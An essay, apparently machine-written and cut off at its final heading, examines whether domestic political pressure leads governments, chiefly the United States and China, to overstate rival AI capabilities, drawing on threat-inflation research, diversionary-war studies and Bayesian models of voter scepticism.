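# Do Governments Overstate Rival AI Capabilities? Domestic Pressure, Voters and Media Control

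## What it means to overstate a rival's AI

Governments regularly make public claims about how good other countries' artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, how much those countries spend on them, and what they mean to do with them. Most of these claims are now made by the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, about each other. Many use race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Some claims credit the rival with more than the evidence supports, and others with less.

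The question of whether domestic trouble makes leaders exaggerate foreign threats is older than AI, and political scientists have two main accounts of it. In the diversionary account, leaders raise foreign threats to draw attention away from trouble at home. In the rational-voter account, voters know what leaders gain from exaggeration and discount their claims, so leaders have less to gain from it. Applying either account to AI requires deciding what counts as an exaggeration, which is harder for software than it was for bombers.

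### Threat inflation and overstatement

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that several of the book's contributors find this definition imperfect. One disagreement is about motive. Rosenberg (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term only for speakers who know they are exaggerating. She uses "threat emphasis" for speakers who sincerely believe the danger is huge and appeal to fear to get action.

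A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defines threat inflation more broadly as any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whether or not the speaker lies. Its example is a beginner on the gentle ski slopes of New Hampshire who hears about avalanches that buried skiers in the Canadian Rockies. The warning is true, but it gives the beginner a false idea of the risk. This broader definition is more useful for studying governments because outsiders can rarely find out what a speaker privately believes.

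Overstating a rival's AI means claiming capabilities that exceed the best estimate available at the time. Threat inflation is broader and can concern anything that makes a danger look bigger, including the rival's motives and the odds that it will strike. A leader can therefore inflate a threat by exaggerating a rival's intentions while describing its AI systems accurately.

Because that definition includes a date, claims are not judged in hindsight. In September 2002 President George W. Bush said that Iraq possessed biological and chemical weapons. The statement was false, but the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* reports that it largely matched what American intelligence agencies believed at the time, so it was an error rather than an overstatement.

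Realist scholars of international relations, who stress how little states can know about each other, doubt that anyone can draw this line with confidence. As Thrall and Cramer summarize the realist view, leaders work from ambiguous intelligence and reasonably attend to the worst case, and outsiders can seldom tell which estimates were implausible at the time. The objection has force for AI, where the best estimate is usually a range. Only claims outside that range can then count as overstatements, so small exaggerations will go unnoticed. But the objection does not justify a claim that no estimate at the time supported.

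### Four kinds of claim

A speaker who calls a rival "ahead in AI" may be talking about what its systems can do now, what resources it has, what it intends, or how its AI is likely to develop. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Claims about present capability are the easiest to check, at least for systems that a company has released. Anyone can test those, and analysts use the results to estimate a capability gap, the distance between two countries' best systems, usually given in months of progress. These tests are much less exact than counting missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting" and judge current assessments of it imprecise and often inaccurate. Outsiders cannot test systems that a laboratory or an army keeps to itself.

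Resources are chips, money, skilled people and electric power. Analysts can count these roughly, but a large stock of chips shows only what a country could build. Evidence of intentions comes from leaders' speeches, plans and orders, and from what they fund. Rendall and colleagues argue from such evidence that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Claims about where a rival is heading are forecasts, which nobody can check when they are made. One can ask only whether a claim fell within the range that informed forecasters gave at the time, and whether the speaker passed on the forecasters' doubts.

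Speakers often exaggerate when they move from one of these subjects to another. Suppose country A's spies obtain a genuine order in which country B's leaders tell their navy to field, within five years, AI that can find A's submarines. A's analysts believe that B's prototype finds a submarine in about one trial in ten, and only in shallow water. A's president then announces that B is determined to expose A's submarine fleet and already has the AI to do it. The order proves the claim about intent, but the claim about capability is a gross overstatement, even though it draws on the same document.

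Even if B's system succeeds nine times in ten four years later, the president's claim was still an overstatement at the time. But if A's analysts had privately and mistakenly estimated that the prototype succeeded nine times in ten, the president would have made an honest error by repeating their figure.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, found that American officials made this faulty inference in both directions when arguing for war with Iraq. They cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, then cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

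Much talk about an AI race makes no checkable claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both American parties. President Joe Biden said in his farewell address of January 2025 that America, not China, must lead the development of AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America has to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". These statements express wishes, which no measurement could contradict. A House Republican's remark that the country is "in an arms race with China" comes closer to a factual claim, because it implies something about what China is trying to do.

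### Four sources of a wrong claim

Some speakers exaggerate deliberately, stating a higher estimate when they know of a lower one. Others repeat a mistaken estimate in good faith. Overstatement can also come from worst-case planning. Military planners have to prepare for the top of the range, but that figure misleads the public when it is reported without its probability. The Cato chapter describes this as a common way for American leaders to inflate threats without lying. Finally, a speaker can mistake a stated ambition for an achievement.

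In a milder form of that last mistake, a speaker treats a target as a forecast. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* lists its goals: an AI industry in line with competitors by 2020, a world-leading position in some AI fields by 2025, and the status of primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eric Schmidt was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. On 1 November 2017 he told a security conference that the Chinese "will have caught up" by 2020 and that "by 2025, they will be better than us". *Google Exec* (2017) quotes "The government said that" as his basis for this claim.

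Eric Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would surpass the US in AI around 2025. The Chinese government had only said that it hoped for something similar, and for 2025 only in some fields. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) shows that Schmidt wanted to press Washington, which he thought was neglecting the technology. Anyone could have caught the error without secret intelligence, because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) had made the whole plan available in English three months earlier.

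The other three sources are harder for outsiders to tell apart. Distinguishing them means comparing what officials heard in private with what they said in public.

| Source of the wrong claim | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | The speaker has seen a lower estimate | The speaker states a higher one |
| Honest error | Analysts hold a mistaken estimate | The speaker repeats it |
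| Worst-case planning | Analysts give a range and call its top unlikely | The speaker gives the top of the range alone |
| Ambition taken for achievement | Analysts have evidence of a goal | The speaker talks as if the rival had reached it |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) is a model of how to make the comparison. It compared five major speeches by Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell, along with some other officials' statements, with the intelligence available to the speakers at the time. Earlier inquiries had examined the intelligence itself. A 2005 commission, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraqi weapons.

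In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate, the committee's Democratic chairman presented its results (Rockefeller 2008). Many official statements matched the intelligence, which was itself flawed, but claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida did not match it. Officials often expressed more certainty about weapons than the intelligence agencies had, and they left out dissent from analysts in the Energy and State Departments. The committee offered no opinion on why. Rockefeller was on one side of a partisan dispute, since Republicans had wanted the inquiry limited to the quality of the intelligence, but his concession that many statements matched the intelligence did not help his own side.

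Governments usually classify their assessments of a rival's AI programme, so the private half of this comparison is mostly missing. They also choose what to release. Rockefeller complained that the Bush administration could declassify whatever supported its case, while anyone who disclosed the rest for the sake of balance risked prosecution. Independent sources are scarce. The Cato chapter notes that few organisations can afford the surveillance needed to track foreign missiles, and a foreign laboratory's unreleased model is no easier to observe. For older disputes, such as the Soviet missile lead that American politicians alleged around 1960, the secret material is now available in opened archives.

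Short of an archive, Kaufmann's criteria offer some help. He gives four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- a consistent run of worst-case assertions on matters that have little to do with one another
- double standards in weighing intelligence
- circular logic

Detecting a double standard requires access to the intelligence, but independent experts can help identify the other signs in public speeches. An official who assumes the worst about a rival's chips, engineers, power grid and military plans all at once probably did not judge each one separately.

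How much exaggeration is deliberate remains in dispute. The Cato chapter argues that scholars blame misperception too readily, partly because people conceal dishonesty and because misperception is a problem scholars can offer to fix. But in the psychological research that Thrall and Cramer review, people protect their egos and past decisions by biasing their own judgement, so a leader whose claims look self-serving may believe them all. Private papers would then show that the leader held the inflated estimate in good faith, and the table above would class it as honest error.

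### Speakers, pressure at home and control of the press

A head of government's wrong claims are the hardest to excuse, because a head of government has the best access to intelligence and the power to release it. Legislators know less, which is partly why the Senate committee left their statements out of its Iraq inquiry. Members of Congress did not receive the president's daily briefing, and they received the main intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons three days before the expected vote.

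Agencies have budgets to defend, and Rosenberg points out that officials face worse consequences for devoting too few resources to a threat than too many. Company heads can gain from alarm too. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying behind the race narrative to the technology industry, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that lists investments and looser regulation among the rewards.

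Unlike incumbents, opposition candidates have an incentive to say that a rival country has pulled ahead, because they can blame the incumbent for it. An incumbent who says so partly admits to letting it happen, which may be one reason leaders also boast. President Donald Trump, in a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote, insists that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". Rosenberg finds that politicians usually lose more by seeming to underrate a threat than by overrating it, though she notes an exception from 2012, when Barack Obama mocked his challenger Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat.

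Domestic pressure means conditions at home that endanger a leader's position, such as a weak economy, low approval, protest, scandal or a close election. Rosenberg reads Trump's talk of a "Chinese Virus" in 2020 as an attempt to divert attention from his administration's handling of the pandemic. Domestic pressure rises and falls, while an agency's wish for a larger budget or a company's wish for lighter rules stays constant. An overstatement can therefore be self-interested without being evidence that domestic pressure produces overstatements.

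State control of the media is a government's power to decide what news outlets report, through ownership, censorship or instruction. Thrall and Cramer describe threat inflation as a sequence in which elites perceive a threat, devise a message, push it through the news media, and either sway public opinion or fail to. State control affects the third step. In the Iraq debate, the American administration controlled the secret intelligence but not the newspapers, and Kaufmann faults the press, independent experts and the opposition for failing to check the administration.

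Where the state runs the press, those checks hardly exist, and an article in an official newspaper is itself a government claim. Newspapers there also cannot report freely on strikes or a failing bank, so outsiders have trouble knowing when the leadership was under domestic pressure.

### What a test needs

To find out whether domestic pressure leads governments to overstate a rival's AI, a researcher needs a dated claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The researcher must compare it with the best estimate at that date from someone without a stake in it. The test also needs a measure of pressure chosen beforehand, such as an approval rating, and a comparison period in which the same government was under little pressure.

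Measuring how much domestic pressure adds to overstatement requires a calmer period for comparison. In a hypothetical example, a president in a bad year says the rival is three months behind when the best estimate is nine, an overstatement of six months. If the same president said two months in a calm year when the best estimate was eight, the overstatement was also six months, and the bad year added nothing. If the calm-year claim was seven months against an estimate of eight, the overstatement grew from one month to six, and pressure may explain the other five.

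A stronger claim about a rival's AI that coincides with a fall in the president's approval is only a candidate for overstatement, because the rival may have released an impressive system that same month. Comparing the claim with a benchmark from the same date solves part of this problem, but officials who are honestly alarmed by a surprise may still overestimate the rival for a while, whatever the polls show. Counting how often a leader mentions the rival measures something different. A leader in trouble might talk about Chinese AI every day and describe it accurately each time, which would fit the diversionary account without any overstatement.

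Political pressure can also distort the benchmark, which is the government's private estimate. Rockefeller reported that administration officials had pressed intelligence analysts before the Iraq war to support links between Iraq and the attacks of 11 September. Such pressure moves the private estimate closer to the public claim, so the measured overstatement shrinks. A researcher who relied on the government's own files would therefore find the least exaggeration where officials had pressed analysts hardest.

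## Theory: foreign threats as a diversion from trouble at home

The diversionary account began as a theory of war. In its original form, which Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, take from Levy's review *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989), it holds that leaders become more likely to start a conflict as their risk of losing office grows. A war counts as diversionary because of its purpose. The leader fights to stay in power, not to serve the public's interests abroad. Motives are hard to observe, so most of the research tests the steps that lead up to the decision:

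1. The leader is in danger of losing office and knows it.
2. A foreign threat makes people feel more united, or gives them somebody else to blame.
3. Support for the leader rises, by enough and for long enough to make a difference to their survival.
4. The leader expects this to happen and raises a threat that they would otherwise have left alone.

The fourth step does not follow from the others. A president's support can surge in a crisis that someone else started, and a desperate leader may judge a foreign adventure too risky whatever its effect on the polls.

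### Unity, blame and the rally effect

Chiozza and Goemans trace the idea behind the second step to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote in 1898 that conflict with outsiders binds a group together. A threat from abroad reminds people of their nationality, and they set aside their quarrels with one another and with their leader.

In scapegoating, by contrast, the leader blames foreigners for a failed policy. Suppose a country's steel towns are losing their mills. A president who responds by warning about a rival's new missiles is hoping the threat will unite the country, since the missiles have nothing to do with the mills. A president who says the rival's cheap steel closed the mills is scapegoating. A leader who wants unity has a reason to exaggerate what the rival can do, because the rival needs to look dangerous, whereas a scapegoat can be a weak country as long as it looks guilty.

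The rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for a leader during a foreign crisis. Alrababa'h and Blaydes (2020), in *Authoritarian media and diversionary threats*, list two explanations. One is patriotism, and the other is that politicians and commentators talk about the crisis instead of problems at home, so the public hears less criticism. The paper also cites research that found the largest rallies among supporters of the opposition party and among people who know least about politics. The result for opposition supporters is unsurprising, since most of a president's own supporters already approve.

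Alrababa'h and Blaydes see wide support in the evidence for a temporary rally, while Chiozza and Goemans call the record "decidedly mixed". Even a reliable rally might be of little use to a leader whose election is a year away, because the gain in the polls would last only a few weeks.

### Gambling for resurrection

Leaders may have reason to start a conflict even if the public doesn't rally behind them. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, argue that citizens find it especially hard to make a chief executive act as they wish in foreign interventions, where the executive is likely to know much more than the public. A leader who expects to lose office soon has little to lose from a defeat but could gain a great deal from a victory.

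In the following invented example, two leaders each consider starting a crisis that they have a 30 percent chance of winning.

| Chance of keeping office | Insecure leader | Secure leader |
|---|---|---|
| After staying at peace | 20% | 90% |
| After winning the crisis | 80% | 95% |
| After losing the crisis | 5% | 30% |
| On average, if the leader starts the crisis | 27.5% | 49.5% |

A crisis gives the insecure leader a 27.5 percent chance of staying in office (0.3 × 80 plus 0.7 × 5), compared with 20 percent in peace. The secure leader has a 90 percent chance in peace and would lose almost half of it in a crisis. If a victory is worth 10 to the country and a defeat is worth minus 20, the crisis has an expected value of minus 11, so the insecure leader gains by doing something that harms everyone else.

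The argument holds only if victory greatly improves an insecure leader's chance of staying in office. If winning raised that chance only to 40 percent, the gamble would give the leader a 15.5 percent chance overall, and peace would be the better choice. Chiozza and Goemans therefore accept that leaders gamble in this way only if the evidence shows that insecure leaders start more conflicts and that victory makes them safer.

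### From wars to words

Morgan and Bickers (1992), in *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force*, argued that diversion from trouble at home should typically stop short of war. Threats, shows of force and small operations may be enough to make the public feel threatened, and they carry less risk. They also argued that leaders worry most about losing the groups that keep them in power. Comparing American uses of force between 1953 and 1976 with the president's support inside his own party, they found strong support for this revised theory.

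Their second argument is hard to reconcile with the research on rallies. If rallies are largest among opposition voters, a president who has lost his own party gets the least help from a crisis among the voters he most needs. Perhaps presidents overestimate how much a crisis will help them, or have an aim other than a rise in the polls, such as quieting their party's critics.

Leaders can also try to divert attention without using force. Alrababa'h and Blaydes define diversionary rhetoric as an emphasis on risks to the nation that draws citizens' attention away from serious problems at home. A speech takes little effort, and even a government too weak to fight can make one, so if the diversionary account is right, such speeches should be far more common than diversionary wars. Researchers have looked for this rhetoric in the words of American presidents, and Alrababa'h and Blaydes looked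 for it in Syrian state newspapers. A drawback of such rhetoric is that any leader can make an alarming speech, so it doesn't show that the leader takes the threat seriously, as a war does.

### Do insecure leaders start more crises?

Chiozza and Goemans tested the account on 1,505 leaders who held office in 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Their data have one entry for each leader in each year, so the United States has two entries for 1953, one for Harry Truman and one for Dwight Eisenhower. This lets them attribute that year's crisis with Guatemala to Eisenhower, who had just taken office.

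A leader's insecurity in office might cause crises, and crises might cause insecurity, so a correlation between them would be hard to interpret. Chiozza and Goemans first estimated each leader's risk of losing office and propensity to start a crisis from circumstances such as regime type, economic growth and time in office. They then used each estimate to help explain the other. This method needs some factors that affect only one of the two. They assumed, for instance, that a leader's age affects survival in office but not the decision to start a crisis, and that the number of neighbouring countries affects the decision but not survival.

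Both results go against the diversionary account. Leaders at low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders at high risk. For democratic leaders, the estimated chance of starting one in a given year was 2.8 percent at low risk and 0.9 percent at high risk. The prospect of a crisis did not protect leaders either. A democratic leader at peace had about a 9 percent chance of losing office in a year when the estimated likelihood of starting a crisis was low, and a 34 percent chance when it was high.

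The evidence supports the gambling argument slightly better. Victory cut a democratic leader's overall risk of losing office from about 17 percent a year to 9 percent, but insecure leaders still did not start conflicts more often than secure ones. Earlier scholars had suggested that popular leaders can survive a failure. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, build a model in which fear of losing office restrains democratic leaders, so that a president who cannot run again is more prone to war. But Chiozza and Goemans found that defeat left leaders no more likely to lose office than peace did, which makes it harder to argue that insecure leaders hold back because they fear defeat. Both could be true if leaders start only the crises they could lose and still stay in office.

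The study measures a leader's insecurity by the year and from slow-moving conditions, without polls, scandals or protests, so it could miss a president whose approval collapses in March and recovers by October. The main effect also shrank by half, from a coefficient of −0.330 to −0.165, when Chiozza and Goemans allowed the outcomes of conflicts to influence the decision to start one, though it remained statistically significant. The most important limit is that the study counts only threats and uses of force. A leader who is too insecure to risk a crisis might well give a speech instead, which would not appear in the data.

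Chiozza and Goemans also offer a reason why other studies disagree. They estimate that economic growth makes leaders safer in office, which raises the chance that they start a crisis, but that growth also lowers that chance directly. Because these effects roughly cancel, a researcher who simply compared growth with conflict would find no relationship.

Other reviews of the statistical evidence also find limited support for the theory. Fravel's *The Limits of Diversion* (2010) describes two decades of results as mixed and often contradictory. According to *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes*, the support came from studies of the United States during the Cold War, the period Morgan and Bickers studied, and there is little evidence that the pattern holds in general.

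### The Chinese record

Fravel (2023), in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war*, finds that Chinese leaders have "rarely, if ever," started a conflict purely as a diversion, although they have faced famine, revolt and mass protest. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation drive of 1958, China signed nonaggression treaties with several neighbours and settled border disputes with six states. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Deng Xiaoping called for calm abroad and China repaired its relations with Indonesia, Vietnam and others. The Shanghai stock index fell by almost 45 percent between June 2015 and February 2016, and no violent crisis followed. Fravel's earlier article, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, argued that threats to the regime at home make Chinese leaders more willing to compromise over territory.

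The hardest case for Fravel is China's 1969 ambush of Soviet troops on Zhenbao Island. The party historian Danhui Li contends that Mao approved it to unite the party before its congress that April. Fravel replies that a leader who wanted a diversion would have acted in 1967, when unrest peaked, and that the Soviet Union had doubled its forces on the border. The timing does not settle the question, because Mao may have wanted unity most when he was trying to end the turmoil, as Li's account implies.

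Fravel gives two reasons for the general pattern. The party can censor news, steer opinion and suppress protest, so it seldom needs a distraction. It also has few suitable enemies. Beating the Philippines over a disputed reef would impress few people in China, and a failed attack on Taiwan could bring the government down.

He does think that trouble at home makes China touchier. Its leaders fear that foreigners will exploit their weakness, so they react harshly to show resolve. They attacked India in 1962, for example, and reacted harshly again when Japan bought three disputed islands in 2012. These reactions are aimed at foreign governments, although to outsiders they can look just like diversion.

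*Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reaches the opposite conclusion. It draws on more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. When the Shanghai exchange fell by 5 to 15 percent, the Chinese government became twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States. The commentary argues that the regime has used the exchange mainly to reward the elite, who have reason to turn against the leader when prices fall, and that a dispute can make the leader more popular and so harder for them to remove. It attributes up to 40 percent of the conflict that China initiates with the United States to this motive.

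The findings differ partly because Fravel looks for wars and violent crises, while the Brookings data include disputes that are mostly posturing. In 2010, when the Shanghai market lost a third of its value, the editor of the nationalist *Global Times* privately told the American ambassador not to worry, because China's belligerence was "necessary to satisfy the Chinese people". Beijing softened its line once the market steadied in July. Both findings can be true if Chinese leaders avoid wars but use lesser disputes as a diversion.

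The Brookings estimate may reflect reverse causation, because a brewing quarrel with Washington can frighten investors and push the market down. Controls for earlier conflict only partly remove that possibility. The stock index may also have become a poorer measure of discontent among the elite. Only 9 percent of households held shares in 2011, but Fravel describes the 2015 crash as a source of anger among ordinary investors.

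### A threat without a crisis

Nearly all of this theory concerns events that happen on a particular date, such as an invasion, an ultimatum or a ship running onto a reef. A rival's progress in AI has no such date. It shows up in test scores and chip counts, which most people never see, and a better model from a foreign laboratory doesn't force commentators to stop discussing prices or wages. Neither explanation of the rally effect applies easily, and any gain in support is probably smaller than in a military crisis. An impressive release may cause a brief scare, but the rival chooses when to release it.

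Talk of a technology race, however, avoids the shortage of suitable enemies that Fravel describes, because a leader can point to a rival strong enough to worry people without risking defeat in battle. A leader can also return to the theme for years. The theory therefore most directly predicts more talk about the rival in bad times, whether or not the talk is accurate.

The theory's prediction about exaggeration depends on the leader's purpose. A leader who wants to unite the public needs a frightening rival, but not one that has overtaken the country during the leader's time in office. The safer claim is that the country is ahead but the rival is catching up fast and intends to dominate, which exaggerates the rival's intentions and prospects more than its current systems. Rival AI makes a poor scapegoat, because it is hard to blame a foreign laboratory for inflation or a corruption scandal.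 If a troubled government is instead trying to deter foreigners, as Fravel thinks China does, it has reason to boast about its own AI and no obvious reason to exaggerate anyone else's.

The best measure of domestic pressure depends on the version of the theory. If the aim is to win over the whole public, a president's overall approval rating is the natural choice. If Morgan and Bickers are right, support within the president's own party is better. For China, the Brookings argument suggests using the mood of senior officials, which outsiders can only infer.

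Gambling for resurrection applies to exaggerated claims in one respect. Suppose a leader exaggerates a rival's AI, the truth will come out only after the next election, and exposure will lower the leader's approval by ten points if the leader is still in office. A leader with a 90 percent chance of re-election expects to lose nine points, and one with a 20 percent chance expects to lose two. The insecure leader therefore has less reason to be careful, but only if voters do not learn the truth before they vote.

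## Theory: voters who expect leaders to exaggerate

The diversionary account works only if the public responds to a leader's warnings. In the rational-voter account, voters discount those warnings, and whether exaggerating still helps the leader depends on how much they discount them.

Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, considers the extreme case of a speaker who wants the audience to do the same thing whatever the facts are and can say anything without penalty. Such a speaker would always choose the most persuasive words, so listeners would learn nothing from them and keep their existing beliefs. Since political speech does sometimes persuade people, at least one of these assumptions must be too strong. The simplest to relax is that every speaker wants to manipulate the audience.

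### How far to believe a warning

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Voters think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's AI is strong, and only the leader knows whether it is. A share *s* of leaders face pressure at home and always say it is strong. The rest report truthfully. Voters know *s* but not which kind of leader they have.

Suppose the rival is strong in 30 of 100 such situations and weak in the other 70. Every leader says "strong" when the rival is strong, and leaders under pressure also say it when the rival is weak. If a fifth of leaders are under pressure, there are 30 true alarms and 14 false ones (a fifth of 70). A voter who hears "strong" should therefore put the chance that it is true at 30 in 44, or 0.68. In general, the chance is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*), where *p* is the voters' starting belief that the rival is strong and *s* is the share of leaders under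 pressure.

| Share of leaders under pressure | True alarms | False alarms | Voters' belief after hearing "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 | 14 | 0.68 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 35 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |

Suppose voters will back a costly policy, such as a large subsidy for chip factories, only if they think the rival is more likely strong than weak. A warning then wins their support only if fewer than 43 percent of leaders are under pressure. When every leader is under pressure, which is Little's extreme case, voters still see a 30 percent chance that the rival is strong, the same as before the warning.

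Voters who reason this way still make mistakes. With a fifth of leaders under pressure, they back the subsidy in 44 cases out of 100, although the rival is strong in only 30. But leaders can't make them more fearful on average. In the other 56 cases the leader says "weak", and voters believe it completely, because nobody in the model plays down a strong rival. Over all 100 cases, the average probability that voters assign to a strong rival is still 0.30. The same holds for any audience that updates its beliefs correctly, as Little proves.

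The 43 percent limit also appears in a well-known example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge thinks that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths (43 percent) of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. If the investigation incriminated a larger share of the innocent, she would stop convicting.

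The prosecutor has an advantage over a politician because the law requires prosecutors to report whatever the investigation finds, while a politician can ignore an inconvenient finding. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a report that follows the official procedure with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the leader wants. Its readers can't tell which has happened. Readers of a published intelligence assessment face much the same problem when officials may have pressured the analysts.

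Voters will tolerate more exaggeration about a rival they already suspect of being strong. If they began by thinking there was a 40 percent chance that the rival was strong, instead of 30 percent, warnings would persuade them until two-thirds of leaders were under pressure. They are therefore more likely to believe an exaggerated claim about Chinese AI than the same claim about a country with few laboratories.

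When half of all leaders are under pressure, voters discount warnings so heavily that they ignore every one, including the 30 true ones. A secure leader who truthfully reports a dangerous rival then can't get support for a response.

The model assumes that voters can't tell which leaders are under pressure, but approval ratings, recessions and many scandals are public. If voters could see a leader's situation exactly, they would fully believe a secure leader's warning, and a pressured leader's warning would leave their belief at 0.30. The two accounts disagree most here, because in the diversionary account leaders talk up a threat when they are in trouble, which is when such talk works worst if voters can see the trouble. Real voters see only part of a leader's situation. They can look up the polls but may not know that a president's own party is planning a revolt.

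### The chance of exposure

Pressured leaders in the model exaggerate automatically, whereas real leaders weigh the risk. Suppose a leader gains *b* from a successful exaggeration, the public later learns the truth with probability *v*, and the leader loses *k* if exposed. The leader expects to benefit from exaggerating only if *b* is greater than *v* times *k*. If *b* is 1 and *k* is 4, the chance of exposure must be below 0.25. If an insecure leader, who may lose office before the penalty arrives, counts it as only 0.8, exaggerating is worthwhile however likely exposure is.

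The gain in turn depends on whether voters respond. Suppose that 60 percent of leaders are under pressure and the chance of exposure is 0.1, so the expected penalty is 0.4. If all the pressured leaders exaggerated, voters' belief would be 0.42 and they would ignore the warnings, leaving those leaders to risk a penalty for nothing. If none of them exaggerated, voters would believe every warning, and each pressured leader would be tempted to start. The only stable outcome is in between:

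- About 71 percent of the pressured leaders exaggerate, which is 43 percent of all leaders. This leaves voters exactly undecided.
- Undecided voters back the policy after 40 percent of warnings. A leader's expected gain is then 0.4, the same as the expected penalty.

If the chance of exposure doubles to 0.2, leaders exaggerate just as often, but voters now respond to 80 percent of warnings. Better verification makes voters more trusting but does not make leaders more honest until the chance of exposure passes 0.25, when exaggeration stops.

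Exaggerated claims about AI are most likely to be exposed when they concern a released system, which outsiders can test within days. A forecast for 2030 cannot be proved wrong before an election in 2028. If leaders consider the risk of exposure at all, we should expect them to exaggerate a rival's secret work, intentions and prospects more than its released systems.

Little adds that when people can check facts, speakers have reason to disclose even those that only modestly help their case, because saying nothing looks worse. A government that warns about a rival's released model without citing test results should therefore make voters suspicious. A speaker's concern for reputation is a less reliable safeguard against exaggeration. Speakers who want to look competent often tell the truth, but Little notes that they may also say what their audience already believes or claim more than their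 information supports.

### Voters who discount too little

Voters may know that leaders exaggerate without knowing how often. *The Political Economy of Warfare* (Glaeser, 2006) models politicians who can pay to spread a false story that a peaceful country is planning to attack. Citizens who hear the story revise their belief using the same formula as above, with their general distrust in place of the share of leaders under pressure.

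In earlier work Glaeser derived the level of distrust from what politicians did, so citizens' beliefs were fully rational. In this model he sets the level by assumption, so it can be too low. If voters assume that a fifth of leaders raise false alarms but three-fifths do, they will think a warning has a 68 percent chance of being true when the correct figure is 42 percent, and they will back a policy they should reject. Glaeser concludes that leaders are more likely to lie to a trusting population and to take it to war.

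The two accounts therefore disagree partly about how sceptical voters are. Diversion can work on voters who are sceptical but not sceptical enough. Glaeser gives two reasons why it might work even in a democracy. Governments seem to have special knowledge of foreign threats through their intelligence agencies, and once most people believe in a threat, journalists may fear looking foolish or unpatriotic if they question it. He expects false stories to be more common where the government controls the media.

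In Glaeser's model, politicians spread false stories only to win support for a war, because spreading them takes resources and brings no benefit by itself. In diversionary rhetoric, by contrast, the speech itself helps the leader. If Glaeser is right, exaggerated claims about a rival's AI should cluster around decisions that need votes or money, such as a subsidy bill or new export controls, whether or not the leader is doing badly in the polls. A researcher who finds more exaggeration during a recession would need to check that the government was not also promoting a bill at the time.

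### Toughness as proof of ability

Voters also judge leaders by what they do. Hess and Orphanides (1995) modelled gambling for resurrection, in which a leader facing a failing economy goes to war in the hope of proving to be a good war leader. In Glaeser's version, voters already know how good the incumbent is at war but know nothing about the challenger. A war makes this difference in what voters know matter, so an incumbent who is good at war but otherwise unpopular may start one.

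*A Model of Conflict and Leadership* (Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak, 2022) explains why leaders might be too tough even when the economy is healthy. In the model, a leader divides a piece of land between the citizens and an insurgent group. Keeping more land for the citizens provokes a more damaging insurgency, but able leaders can contain an insurgency more easily. Voters can't observe ability, so they re-elect leaders who keep enough land.

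In one numerical example, ability ranges from 0 to 1. Voters would want a leader with an ability of 0.5 to keep 1.5 units of land, but they require 1.69 units for re-election, so the leader keeps 1.69. Every leader with an ability between 0.22 and 0.69 does the same. Voters end up with more conflict than they want, and they re-elect leaders with abilities between 0.22 and 0.44, whom they would replace if they could see ability directly. The problem gets worse as office becomes more valuable to politicians. When the reward for re-election rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the required land rises from 1.69 to 1.8 units.

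Politicians who are hawks by conviction have an advantage in this system, because they want to keep the land anyway and voters can't tell conviction from skill. In Hess and Orphanides's model, leaders fight to prove themselves in a slump, so conflicts should follow the business cycle. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that their own model has no such link, which gives a way to test the two against each other.

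Both models concern actions, and tough actions are informative because weak leaders find them harder to take. The argument therefore applies better to policies such as export controls, which reduce sales for the country's own chip makers, than to warnings about Chinese AI. But a leader who has adopted a tougher policy than the evidence supports might still exaggerate the rival's capabilities to justify it.

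### Rallying as a rational choice

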